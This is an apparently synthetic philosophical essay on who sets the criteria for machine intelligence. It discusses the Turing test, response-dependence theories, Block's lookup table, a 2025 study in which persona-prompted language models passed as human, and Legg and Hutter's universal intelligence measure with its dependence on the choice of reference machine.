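# Who sets the criteria for machine intelligence, and whether machines' standards could diverge from human judgement

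## What it means to attribute intelligence by a criterion

To call a machine intelligent is to judge it by a standard. The standard may be as loose as "it answered me sensibly" or as exact as a score on a set of puzzles, and the verdict on the same machine can change with the standard. Who decides what counts as intelligence in a machine? Could machines come to use a standard of their own, by which a system counts as intelligent when people judge that it is not, or the reverse? These questions are separate from those of consciousness and moral standing, because a person can decide whether a system is intelligent without deciding whether it feels anything.

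Experts have never agreed on a standard for intelligence, partly because people use the word to mean several different things. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions, no two quite alike, according to *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus.

### Concept, criterion, test, attribution, fact

In *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices*, the philosopher Hertzberg explains what a criterion is with the example of a goal in football, which can also illustrate several related terms. Everyone in the stadium has the *concept* of a goal because they know what the teams are trying to do and how a goal changes the score. The *criterion* of a goal is that the ball passes the goal line while in play. A camera trained on the line is a *test*, a procedure meant to show whether the ball has crossed, and it can fail if a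 player blocks its view. The referee who awards the goal makes an *attribution*, a judgement that this was a goal. If he awards it because he saw the ball cross, he has also *recognised a fact*, which was true before he blew his whistle and would have been true even if he had been looking the other way.

Intelligence has the same five parts, though they are less clearly laid out. The concept is what two people share when they disagree about whether a crow or a chess program is intelligent, rather than mean different things by the word. A criterion is a condition, and meeting it counts as being intelligent. A test is supposed to show whether a system meets the condition, but it can pass a system that doesn't or fail one that does. An attribution is somebody's judgement that a system is intelligent, and people often make one without a criterion in mind.

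In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Both may be right, but nobody can check their claims until one of them says what would count as AGI.

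People disagree about whether attributing intelligence to something ever means recognising a fact, and the answer matters a good deal. Intelligence might be like a ball being over the line, which is true whatever the referee thinks. Or it might be like the position of a club's treasurer, who is treasurer only because the members voted for her, so nobody could have discovered that she was treasurer before the vote.

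The most common mistake is to treat the test as the criterion. The psychologist Edwin Boring did this deliberately in 1923. Notes from the Circus recounts that, when explaining the new mental tests to readers of the *New Republic*, he wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test" and defended this as a narrow definition but the only rigorous place to start. But if intelligence is just doing well on the test, the test can never miss an intelligent person or pass an unintelligent one.

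### Criteria and symptoms

Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished criteria from mere evidence in *The Blue Book*, notes he dictated to his Cambridge students in the 1930s. When someone asks how we know that something is so, we may answer with a criterion, which is part of what the relevant word means, or with what Wittgenstein called a symptom, which experience has taught us to expect along with the criterion. For example, a person outside a stadium can tell from the crowd's roar that the home team has scored. The roar is a symptom, because it is not part of what "goal" means and the crowd may be roaring at something else.

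People cite fluent conversation, a high exam score or a won game of chess as grounds for calling a machine intelligent. Do these define intelligence, or do they merely accompany it? Wittgenstein did not think such questions always have an answer. He observed that doctors manage well enough using the names of diseases without ever deciding which signs define a disease and which merely go with it. If pressed to say, most of us could only decide arbitrarily. We seem to use "intelligent" in the same way.

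Hertzberg thinks later commentators relied on the *Blue Book* passage more than Wittgenstein's own practice warrants. He counts 41 remarks in *Philosophical Investigations* that use the word "criterion", 21 of them in a question. Wittgenstein sometimes hints that there is no criterion, and sometimes that it varies with the context. Of the 41 remarks, 39 concern things we attribute to persons, such as understanding, reading or being able to do something. Applying the idea to machines therefore extends it, which may be legitimate but needs an argument.

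Hertzberg argues that for people inside a practice a criterion is often just a given, and that they may have to reflect before they notice what they have been going by. This is a reply to an earlier commentator, Rogers Albritton, who described criteria as things that people accept, adopt or fix. Those verbs, like "sets" in the question of who sets the criterion, suggest a decision, but on Hertzberg's view people can have a criterion of intelligence without having chosen it or being able to state it.

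Criteria also change. The criterion for death used to be that the heart had stopped, but in some countries the legal criterion is now that the brain has ceased to function. The two give the same answer for most deaths. They differ only in unusual cases, such as when a patient's heart keeps beating with a ventilator's help after the brain has ceased to function. Two criteria can therefore agree for a very long time before anyone encounters a case where they differ.

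### How machines take tests

A *language model*, such as GPT-6 Astra, is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to continue, answer or summarise what a user writes. Researchers compare models using a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks use a *verifier*, a procedure that checks an answer without relying on anyone's opinion, for instance by running code the model has written or checking a formal proof line by line. Benchmarks without a verifier need somebody to judge the answers.

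A model takes a benchmark through a *harness*, the software that determines what the model sees, what it can remember from one step to the next and which actions it can take. The choice of harness can greatly change the score. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a benchmark that places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system must work out the goal. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, and 99.9% on a harness that preserved OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and a system's performance on one occasion can fall well short of what it is able to do.

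*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, has several competing definitions, but roughly means a machine whose abilities are as broad as a person's. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes how the technical term's meaning has drifted since it left the scientific papers. OpenAI alone has used two criteria, and a system could meet either without meeting the other. Its charter reserves the term for very autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Under an agreement that OpenAI made with Microsoft in 2023, AGI would count as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, according to documents that *The Information* reported and Notes from the Circus cites.

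How much does a passed test prove? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates four answers in discussing Alan Turing's proposal, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and the same four apply to any test:

- Passing is both necessary and sufficient: whatever passes is intelligent and whatever fails is not.
- Passing is logically sufficient: nothing could pass without being intelligent, though intelligent things might fail.
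- Passing is sufficient unless something else overturns it. The encyclopedia uses "criteria" for conditions of this kind, a weaker sense of the word than the football one.
- Passing raises the probability that the system is intelligent, by an amount that depends on how long and how searching the test was.

People who complain that a conversational test is unfair to creatures that cannot chat with us assume that passing is necessary for intelligence. If passing is not necessary, the complaint does not apply, because failing does not prove that intelligence is absent, though it may still be some evidence of its absence.

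### An invented case: the compressors

Suppose that a group of programs exchanges messages over some months, and the programs come to rate one another by a rule that no human prescribed. Each member submits a program that reproduces the group's past messages exactly, and shorter submissions earn better ratings. Members with good ratings get the difficult work. We can call the group the compressors. Their rule is a *self-set criterion*, meaning one that a system or group of systems adopts for itself.

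The arithmetic is simple. Let *h* be the record of past messages and suppose that it is 1,000,000 bits long. Any member can reproduce *h* by quoting it in full, which takes slightly more than 1,000,000 bits and earns the worst sensible rating. A member that has found a pattern can do better. Say that one member manages it in 40,000 bits and another needs 990,000. The best possible rating is the length of the shortest program that outputs *h*, a quantity that mathematicians call the Kolmogorov complexity of *h*:

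K(*h*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *h* }

Here *p* is a program, |*p*| is its length in bits, and *U* is the fixed machine that runs it. No general method computes K(*h*), so the compressors can only compare the shortest programs they have found so far.

Human graders see noise in the messages. A record can have a short description and still look patternless to anyone who doesn't know that description. For example, a good cipher turns a short key into a million bits that look random under every ordinary statistical check, yet a brief program containing the cipher and the key reproduces all of them.

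The graders can nevertheless verify every rating by running the submitted program, comparing its output with the record and counting the bits. This check doesn't establish whether a low count amounts to intelligence. A member that happened to inherit the key would earn an excellent rating without having worked anything out. If the group's criterion for intelligence is the short program itself, this member is intelligent by the group's standard. But if the short program is only evidence of a knack for finding hidden structure, the member isn't intelligent despite its rating.

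Whether the compressors count as intelligent also depends on which human criterion is applied. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, finds three in use among engineers. Some people call a system intelligent because it uses AI methods. The compressors meet this criterion if they were built from neural networks, but Molina objects that it is circular, since the methods were named for the aim of producing intelligent behaviour, and that it ignores how well the system performs. Others ask whether the system acts rationally, choosing what best serves its goals given its knowledge and resources. The compressors might do well by that standard if their goal is to shorten programs, but success at one task is hard to compare with success at another, and breadth should count too. A third criterion is whether the system reproduces human cognitive abilities such as perception, learning and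 reasoning. The graders have seen nothing in the compressors that meets this criterion, and Molina notes that researchers disagree about whose list of abilities to use.

He concludes that none of the three is decisive and describes such systems instead of defining them. That is sensible for an engineering textbook, but less useful to someone who must decide whether the compressors or their graders are making a mistake. Averaging many benchmarks into a single index still requires a choice because, as Molina says, somebody has to pick the tasks and weight them, and there is no consensus on how.

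### Three kinds of divergence

A *divergence* is a case in which a system counts as intelligent by one standard but not by human judgement, or the reverse. Divergences arise in different ways, and a small change to the story of the compressors can illustrate each one.

| Kind of divergence | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misapplied criterion | Both sides share a criterion and the judges apply it wrongly | The graders accept the short-program rule, but their copy of the messages has errors in it, so they fail a member whose program is correct |
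| Open difference | The sides use different criteria and know it | The graders confirm the 40,000-bit rating and deny that it has anything to do with intelligence, which they take to be skill at solving people's problems |
| Unnoticed difference | The sides use different criteria and the humans do not realise it | The graders see a column headed "ability", take it to rate help given to users, and think that the group has mis-scored its most helpful member |

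A clean copy of the messages can resolve a disagreement caused by misapplying a criterion, but further checking cannot resolve an open difference over the criterion itself, because the two sides already agree on every measurement. An open difference also makes it harder to tell whether the two sides are talking about the same thing. Hertzberg touches on this problem when he says that settling on a criterion is often how we find out whether two speakers mean the same by a word. If the compressors' rule is far enough from anything people would recognise, perhaps the group and the graders do not disagree about intelligence, and the group has a different concept that "intelligence" translates badly.

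The unnoticed difference seems the most troublesome in practice, because to the graders it looks just like an ordinary scoring error. It may also stay hidden for years if the criteria nearly always agree, as the heart and brain criteria for death did. As long as the members with the shortest programs are also the most helpful to users, no one has a reason to ask what the column measures.

### Who sets the criterion

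There are four main views of who sets the criterion, and they differ over which of these divergences can happen. On the first, human judges set it. Intelligence is then a *response-dependent* concept, meaning that whether it applies to something depends partly on how suitable observers respond to that thing. The compressors can be right when a careless or badly placed grader disagrees with them, but not when human judgement at its best does. On the second view, the criterion is a measure independent of judges, perhaps one built from the same mathematics of short programs. Every human could then be wrong about a system at once, and the system could be wrong about itself. On the third, communities and institutions set the criterion through their definitions, benchmarks and contracts. A system can depart from the current standard, and the community may later revise that standard in the system's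 favour or leave it as it is. On the fourth, machines can set criteria of their own, and a divergence could last indefinitely without either side being mistaken, provided that what the machines have set is really a standard.

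## The view that human judges set the criterion

The mathematician Alan Turing gave this view its best-known form, though philosophers still disagree about exactly what he meant. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a question about how well a computer could do in a game.

### The imitation game

In *Deceptive Appearances*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler (2020) describes the game in two stages. In the first, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and the man tries to make him guess wrong. In the second, a computer takes the man's role and pretends to be human, while a person takes the woman's role and tells the truth. The computer passes if it fools the interrogator at least as often as the man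 did. If the man passed for a woman in 30 of 100 games, for example, the computer must pass for a human in at least 30 of 100.

Turing proposed to test a computer by counting the interrogator's mistakes rather than by setting it problems to find out what it could do. His 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* suggests why. In its last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", he wrote that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own "state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. If we can explain and predict what it does, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people may therefore disagree about whether the same object is intelligent because one of them has found out the rules it follows.

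Turing then described the first version of the imitation game, an experiment he had tried himself in a less tidy form. A rather poor chess player plays against either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person who works out each move by following written rules as a computer would. The player may find it hard to tell which opponent he has.

Turing contrasted emotional concepts with mathematical ones. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, takes him to mean that emotional concepts are response-dependent, which means that whether they apply to something depends on how observers react to it. Perhaps a painting that moved no observer could not be beautiful, for example, whereas nobody's reaction affects whether a number is prime. The word "emotional" is confusing here because, as Proudfoot points out, Turing also used it for irrational objections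 to thinking machines and, as a joke, for the reward and punishment signals that would train a machine.

The philosopher Peter Millican thinks that Turing was only warning against prejudice in our judgements of intelligence. Proudfoot replies in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) that nothing else in that part of Turing's report connects emotional concepts with prejudice. A computer also does well in the game precisely when the interrogator imagines intelligence in it, which would be strange if imagining intelligence were the error to avoid.

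### Three readings of the game

Most commentators have taken the game to be a behaviourist test. On this reading, intelligence is just a disposition to behave in certain ways. The philosopher Ned Block summed up this view of intelligence as the disposition to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. A machine with that disposition would be intelligent no matter what went on inside it.

According to the inductive reading, which James Moor defends, intelligence consists of inner processes. We cannot observe these processes in other people, but we infer them from what people do, and a machine that passed a rigorous test would give us good grounds for the same inference. Passing would then be evidence of intelligence, though a machine could pass without being intelligent.

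In *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, Proudfoot (2020) rejects both readings in favour of a third, on which the interrogator's response is part of what makes the machine intelligent. Some philosophers think colour works like this. On their view, a tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal eyesight in normal light, and its physical properties alone would not make it red.

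Her main argument is that the other readings cannot explain the design of the game, including why a behaviourist would test the interrogator, who may simply be gullible, why there is a second contestant, and why the machine has to lie. Against the inductive reading, she cites a 1952 radio discussion in which the mathematician Max Newman said that Turing's rules did not allow anyone to "go behind the scenes" and criticise the machine's method, and Turing did not object.

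The argument works well against behaviourists, who have no obvious use for the deception. Moor has a stronger defence, because a human contestant gives the interrogator something to compare the machine with, and an interrogator who has to choose between two contestants will probably question both harder. Newman's remark also concerns what the players may do during the game, not what a machine proves by winning.

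### Proudfoot's formula

Theories of response-dependence usually start from the general claim that a thing is intelligent if and only if it appears intelligent to suitable observers under suitable conditions. This claim has no definite content until someone specifies the observers and conditions. Proudfoot takes these details from Turing's descriptions of the imitation game. On her formula, a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator, in an unrestricted imitation game, in the actual world.

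An average interrogator is someone who is not an expert on machines. This excludes AI specialists, whom Turing expected to be biased against the machine. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) links his worry to what people now call the AI effect, the habit of explaining away a machine's intelligence once one knows how the machine works. The opposite habit is the ELIZA effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot whose users credited it with understanding.

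An unrestricted game can cover almost any subject, so a program that can only play chess, however well, would fail. The rules also remove some sources of bias. Hiding the machine prevents the interrogator from marking it down for its looks, which Turing thought had nothing to do with thinking. Including a human contestant helps counter the ELIZA effect, because an interrogator who readily sees a mind in any fluent message will see one in both contestants. In contests where judges met the contestants one at a time, the judges often mistook people for machines, apparently because they were afraid of being fooled.

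"Appears intelligent" also has a special meaning. Wheeler takes a machine to appear intelligent, for the purposes of the game, when it fools the interrogator at least as often as the man did in the first stage. The interrogator only has to say which contestant is human, not whether anything is intelligent.

The last clause, "in the actual world", excludes machines that nobody could build. The most famous of these is Block's.

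### Block's lookup machine

Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a table. Its programmers list everything an interrogator might say first and write down a sensible answer to each. They then list everything the interrogator might say next, and so on for the length of the game. During the game the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply. It would do as well as its programmers would, yet it seems no more intelligent than a phone book.

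The table would also be impossibly large. Suppose the interrogator types 300 words, with only two sensible choices for each word. The programmers would need to prepare for 2³⁰⁰ sequences, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. As Proudfoot notes, Block conceded that his machine is only logically possible. Turing and Newman had discussed a similar case in 1952. Newman said that it would take an hour or so to write a routine that found the best chess move by analysing every possible game, but that the routine would take thousands of millions of years to produce the move.

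Behaviourists have to call Block's machine intelligent, because it is disposed to say all the right things. On the inductive reading, its success is misleading evidence of intelligence. Proudfoot's formula does not apply to the machine, because the machine could not exist in the actual world.

That seems too easy, because the formula avoids misclassifying Block's machine only by not classifying it. We can still ask what to say if the arithmetic turned out to be mistaken and engineers built one. Proudfoot considers this in a footnote, citing the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who argues that such a table could be computationally equivalent to a very clever program, in which case neither behaviourists nor believers in inner processes need regard its success as a false positive. Under her formula, the machine would also be intelligent, since it would now exist and would fool average interrogators.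 Anyone who finds that absurd must think that how a machine produces its answers matters, regardless of how interrogators judge them.

### Can every judge be wrong?

The general pattern uses "if and only if", so a machine is not intelligent if every suitable judge, under suitable conditions, denies that it is. No discovery about the machine's workings could then show that the judges were all wrong. Proudfoot's formula does not have this consequence, because it uses only "if". Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might do badly at his game.

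However, Proudfoot also wrote in 2014 that on a theory of this kind an entity must appear intelligent to be intelligent. The two claims are compatible if the game is just one setting in which a machine can appear intelligent. A machine might fail to pass for a person but still appear intelligent to suitable judges who watch it design a bridge. On this view, a machine could not be intelligent if it appeared so to no suitable judge in any suitable setting.

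Individual judges can still err. Someone who calls a tomato grey at dusk is wrong about its colour, and an interrogator who is drunk, hurried or determined never to credit a machine may be wrong about its intelligence. Experiments have since measured some of the biases of human judges. Because judges can err, Proudfoot denies that intelligence is in the eye of the beholder. One of her critics, Bernardo Gonçalves, objects that an objective judgement must depend only on properties that a scientific instrument could measure. Proudfoot replies that a judgement can also be objective by being free from personal bias, and that the rules of the game are meant to remove such bias.

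Much then depends on who counts as a suitable judge. The compressors' graders see only noise in the group's messages, but a grader who had learned the pattern might be impressed. Defining suitable judges as the ones who get it right wouldn't settle which grader is suitable. Wheeler, following the philosopher Crispin Wright, calls for definitions that avoid this trick, since it would make the theory true of any property and therefore uninformative. Turing's rule against experts doesn't have this problem, but it favours the grader who knows less.

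### Wheeler's objection

Wheeler agrees that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent but argues that Proudfoot attributes the wrong version of the idea to him. On the version Wheeler calls the transparency model, having a property is nothing more than producing the relevant response. If redness works this way, anything that looks red to the right people in the right light is red.

He prefers the reference-fixing model, in which people's responses pick out some examples and the underlying nature of those examples determines what else belongs with them. People first identified water as a clear, tasteless liquid, and its underlying nature turned out to be H₂O. Fool's gold looks like gold but isn't, because it has a different nature. Similarly, average interrogators provisionally count a machine as intelligent, presuming it has the kind of computational organisation that intelligence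 consists in. If somebody later opens the machine and finds Block's table, they can withdraw that judgement.

One of his arguments concerns the excluded experts. Turing evidently believed that an AI specialist is mistaken if she refuses to call any machine intelligent once she understands its program. On the transparency model, she is wrong simply because she disagrees with people who know less about the subject, whereas on the reference-fixing model she is wrong about something definite, namely whether the machine has the relevant organisation.

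Wheeler also suspects that the transparency model is circular. We can explain redness by people's sensations of red without assuming that the sensations are themselves red, but explaining intelligence by people's judgements relies on judges who are already intelligent. This problem seems less serious for Proudfoot than he suggests, because her formula covers only computers and her interrogators are human. However, the formula therefore doesn't explain what makes the interrogators intelligent.

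Proudfoot had earlier called it anachronistic to ask which of the two models Turing held. In 2022 she mentions Wheeler's objection only in a note, where she promises to answer it in a later paper. But in the main text she repeats that no property a machine has independently of our responses, including its computational structure, is enough by itself for thinking. Wheeler thinks this claim commits her to transparency. On his model, the right computational structure is enough for thinking.

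Turing's remarks do not settle the matter. He gave the object's properties as much weight as the observer's state of mind, which fits Wheeler's view, but he never said that an inner organisation decides whether something is intelligent. If Wheeler is right, human judges choose the examples of intelligence, but whatever those examples have in common sets the criterion, so all the judges could be wrong about a particular machine. This view also requires the examples to have something in common. Chemists found the same substance in nearly every sample of water, but nobody has found a single computational organisation in everything people call intelligent.

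### Surprise

The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam argue in *What is intelligent life?* that there is no such common nature. They describe intelligence as a label that humans put on a jumble of traits, such as planning, toolmaking and communication, that helped our ancestors survive. These traits usually occur together in people, so a single word works well enough for describing people. But having the word does not prove that it names one thing, just as having the word "phlogiston" did not prove that burnable objects contained a special substance.

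On their account, the brain constantly predicts what will happen, and we call somebody intelligent when they surprise us by solving a problem in a way we did not expect. Noticing this was useful to our ancestors, because a neighbour who had found a new way to survive a leopard was worth copying. It also makes us quick to credit slime moulds with intelligence when they find their way through mazes. Once we understand how the slime mould does it, the surprise fades and we stop calling it intelligent. They expect people to stop calling chatbots intelligent too, as happened with chess computers, and quote the computer scientist Larry Tesler's definition of intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet".

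This is plausible as psychology, and Turing had noticed something similar. He said in 1952 that as soon as one sees cause and effect at work in the brain, one regards the process as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work". But it doesn't follow that we are right to stop calling something intelligent once we understand how it works. If neuroscientists one day explained in full how a mathematician found a proof, their explanation would not make her less intelligent. Nor is a pupil less intelligent because her teacher knows her well enough to predict that she will get the answer right.

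Sometimes, though, an explanation should change our minds. Desmond and Haslam mention California ground squirrels, which chew discarded rattlesnake skin and rub it on themselves to disguise their scent. This looks cunning, but the same squirrels freeze in front of cars. Freezing is a fixed response that hides them from predators that detect movement, and it is useless against traffic. Anyone who took the snakeskin as evidence that squirrels can work out how to respond to a new danger should reconsider. The explanation shows that the squirrels' ability is narrower than it looked, whereas an explanation of the mathematician's proof need not show that. Block's table is more like the squirrel, because it could not produce a reply in a conversation one line longer than its programmers had planned for.

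If this is right, surprise is a sign of intelligence but a poor criterion for it. Desmond and Haslam partly concede this when they say that surprise makes us prone to "false positives". If being surprising made a thing intelligent, a surprised observer could not be wrong to call it intelligent. Their answer is that the mistake concerns the thing's other traits. When we see a sea otter use tools, we may assume that it can also count and plan ahead, because a person who uses tools usually can. If it can't, we are wrong about what the otter can do, but on their view there is no further fact about whether it is intelligent.

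Unlike Proudfoot's view, theirs does not appeal to suitable judges. Intelligence depends on each person's own expectations, so a chatbot can be intelligent to a newcomer but not to its engineer, and neither is wrong. It is then hard to see what the two could be disagreeing about.

### GPT-4.5 in the imitation game

In 2025 Jones and Bergen, two researchers at UC San Diego, ran the game with modern language models and reported the results in *Large language models pass the Turing test*. Each interrogator held two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, and then said which was the person. The researchers instructed two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1, to adopt a humanlike persona. They used ELIZA and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, as baselines.

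| System | Interrogators chose it as the human | Interrogators chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with persona | 56% | 44% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

The result for LLaMa-3.1 did not differ significantly from chance. Interrogators did worse than chance with GPT-4.5, which scored 73%. A perfect imitation of a person would score 50%, so interrogators must have noticed some difference between the two contestants and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

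Whether this counts as a pass depends on the standard used. Jones and Bergen compared the models with chance. Turing compared the machine with a man pretending to be a woman, and by that standard GPT-4.5 would fail only if the man could pass in more than 73% of games. Turing also predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Both models with personas met that threshold, but the two baselines did not.

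GPT-4.5 therefore seems to have done roughly what Proudfoot's formula requires. Many people still declined to call it intelligent, and researchers were disputing in *Nature* in 2026 whether systems of this kind had reached human-level intelligence. Some critics doubt the test conditions were good enough. A poster who shared the abstract on the Effective Altruism Forum did not want to say AI had passed until it did so under other conditions. Turing never specified how long the game should last or how many rounds it needed, so a critic can accept his criterion and still ask for a longer game.

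A deeper doubt is whether the interrogators were responding to intelligence. ELIZA, which mostly turns a user's own words into questions, beat GPT-4o, which can write working software, by two points. That gap is small, and on Proudfoot's formula failing the game doesn't count against GPT-4o. But if more intelligent programs seemed more human, GPT-4o should have been far ahead. Many researchers regard generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as central to intelligence, and five minutes of small talk may require little of them.

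Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that "the Turing test is a game about lying for the models" and that it is relatively easy to prompt them to be indistinguishable from people. Gonçalves had complained that a criterion based on the interrogator's response would reward machines built simply to deceive. Proudfoot replied in 2022 that there was no reason to expect such machines to do better than others, but she was thinking of chatbots with canned remarks. GPT-4.5 is nothing like those chatbots, but the two high scores did come from models instructed to play a part.

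According to *Noosemia* (2025), the game measures only apparent intelligence, or how far a machine's replies make a person feel they are talking to an intelligent being. Anyone who reads it this way can accept the 73% result without concluding anything about whether GPT-4.5 is intelligent. Supporters of the response-dependence view cannot, because they hold that a machine is intelligent if it appears so to the right judges in the right conditions.

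One can still ask which of a judge's responses should count. Most interrogators took GPT-4.5 for a person during the game. An interrogator who then learned the truth might decide that machines are cleverer than she had thought, or that this one had tricked her. Under Proudfoot's formula, only her response during the game counts. Turing had a good reason to hide the machine, since a judge who knows she is talking to one may mark it down for that alone. But she may also change her mind because she has learned something relevant about how it produced its answers, and the formula excludes a change of mind for either reason.

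## The view that a measure independent of judges sets it

Realists about intelligence think that an interrogator's response, during or after the imitation game, does not affect whether GPT-4.5 is intelligent. On their view, a thing is intelligent or not regardless of whether anyone notices, so we can check human judgements against the facts and may find that everybody was wrong.

Realists hope for a measure of intelligence that is based on human judgements at first but can later be used to correct some of them, as happened with temperature. A swimming pool feels cold after a sauna and warm after rolling in snow, but a thermometer gives the same reading in both cases. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot and cold, and later they trusted the readings over their own sensations when the two disagreed.

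Such a measure would be especially useful for things that nobody could mistake for a person. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) looks for a definition of intelligence that is not anchored to humans. It starts from one attributed to the psychologist William James, "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it", and applies it to flatworms. Barium quickly destroys a planarian flatworm's head, but the worm then grows a new head that works in barium. Out of tens of thousands of genes, it finds the handful that solve a problem it has never encountered before.

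A flatworm would always fail the imitation game, but if James's definition is right, flatworms were solving problems flexibly long before any biologist noticed. Pezzulo and Levin recognise that a definition this wide could end up explaining nothing. The definition also gives us no way to compare a worm with a chess computer.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a number that would allow such comparisons. They summed up the definitions they had collected by saying that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned this into a formula:

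Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes everything observed so far and picks the next action. What goes on inside the agent does not enter the formula.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. After each action it returns an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
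- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The best possible rating among the compressors was a quantity of the same kind.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

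Legg and Hutter borrowed rewards from experiments on animals. Nobody can explain to a rat what it is supposed to do, so experimenters reward it when it does the right thing. A test for all machines likewise has to work for machines that cannot understand instructions.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they think it is intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, a principle known as Occam's razor. IQ tests already rely on this principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong.

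Adding up performance across many environments also limits the effect of luck. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?". Players who answer yes get the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player answers yes, and the questioner then shoots him. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might have said no and lived. He succeeds in this environment but would do badly in most others.

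For example, suppose there are only two environments. One rewards an agent for alternating between two buttons and has a complexity of 1 bit, and the other is a small maze with a complexity of 3 bits. Real environments would be more complex. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 from the buttons and 0.2 from the maze, so its score is ½ × 0.9 + ⅛ × 0.2 = 0.475. Agent B is good at the maze and bad at the buttons.

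| Agent | Reward from buttons | Reward from maze | Score if buttons take 1 bit and maze 3 | Score if buttons take 3 bits and maze 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2125 | 0.475 |

A measure like this can disagree with human judges. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue impressed many people, but its score would be very low, because chess is a single environment and takes many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very high either, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from our senses. By contrast, Block's lookup machine would count as intelligent if its table covered enough environments. Legg and Hutter write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

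Legg and Hutter call their measure objective. An earlier, shorter version of their paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), explains that the Turing test needs a panel of judges to decide whether an agent is intelligent, whereas their measure does not. But the last column of the table shows a difficulty, because B now beats A even though both agents behave exactly as before.

### The choice of reference machine

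K(μ) is the length of a program, and that length depends on the machine that runs it, which mathematicians call the reference machine. If the compressors' machine had the group's cipher and key built in, a program of a few bits could reproduce a record that takes 40,000 bits on an ordinary machine.

For many purposes, the choice of machine hardly matters. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other by running a fixed program, so changing the machine changes the complexity of anything by at most the length of that program. If the program is 300 bits long, two people who measure the complexity of a million-bit record on different machines will get results that differ by at most 300 bits. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, complexity is an exponent, so a difference of 300 bits can multiply or divide an environment's weight by 2³⁰⁰. A difference of two bits was enough to put B ahead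 of A.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the effect need not be minor. They examined AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones a higher probability and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure.

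Leike and Hutter then constructed a reference machine on which AIXI scores badly, based on the first action AIXI takes. Suppose AIXI first presses the left button. The machine gives 99.9% of the total weight to an environment where pressing left first earns nothing forever and pressing anything else first earns full reward forever. On that machine, AIXI scores no more than 0.001, while every agent that starts with the right button scores at least 0.999.

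They also kept the measure fixed and changed the machine inside AIXI. This can make AIXI dogmatic, meaning that it follows an arbitrary rule, such as "do nothing", because it is nearly certain that breaking the rule even once would bring zero reward forever. It never breaks the rule, so it never finds out whether this is true. This AIXI still gets the highest possible score when the measure uses the same machine as it does, but it can get almost the lowest when the measure uses another. Conversely, for any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, we can choose a machine for the measure that brings the agent's score as close as we like to the maximum.

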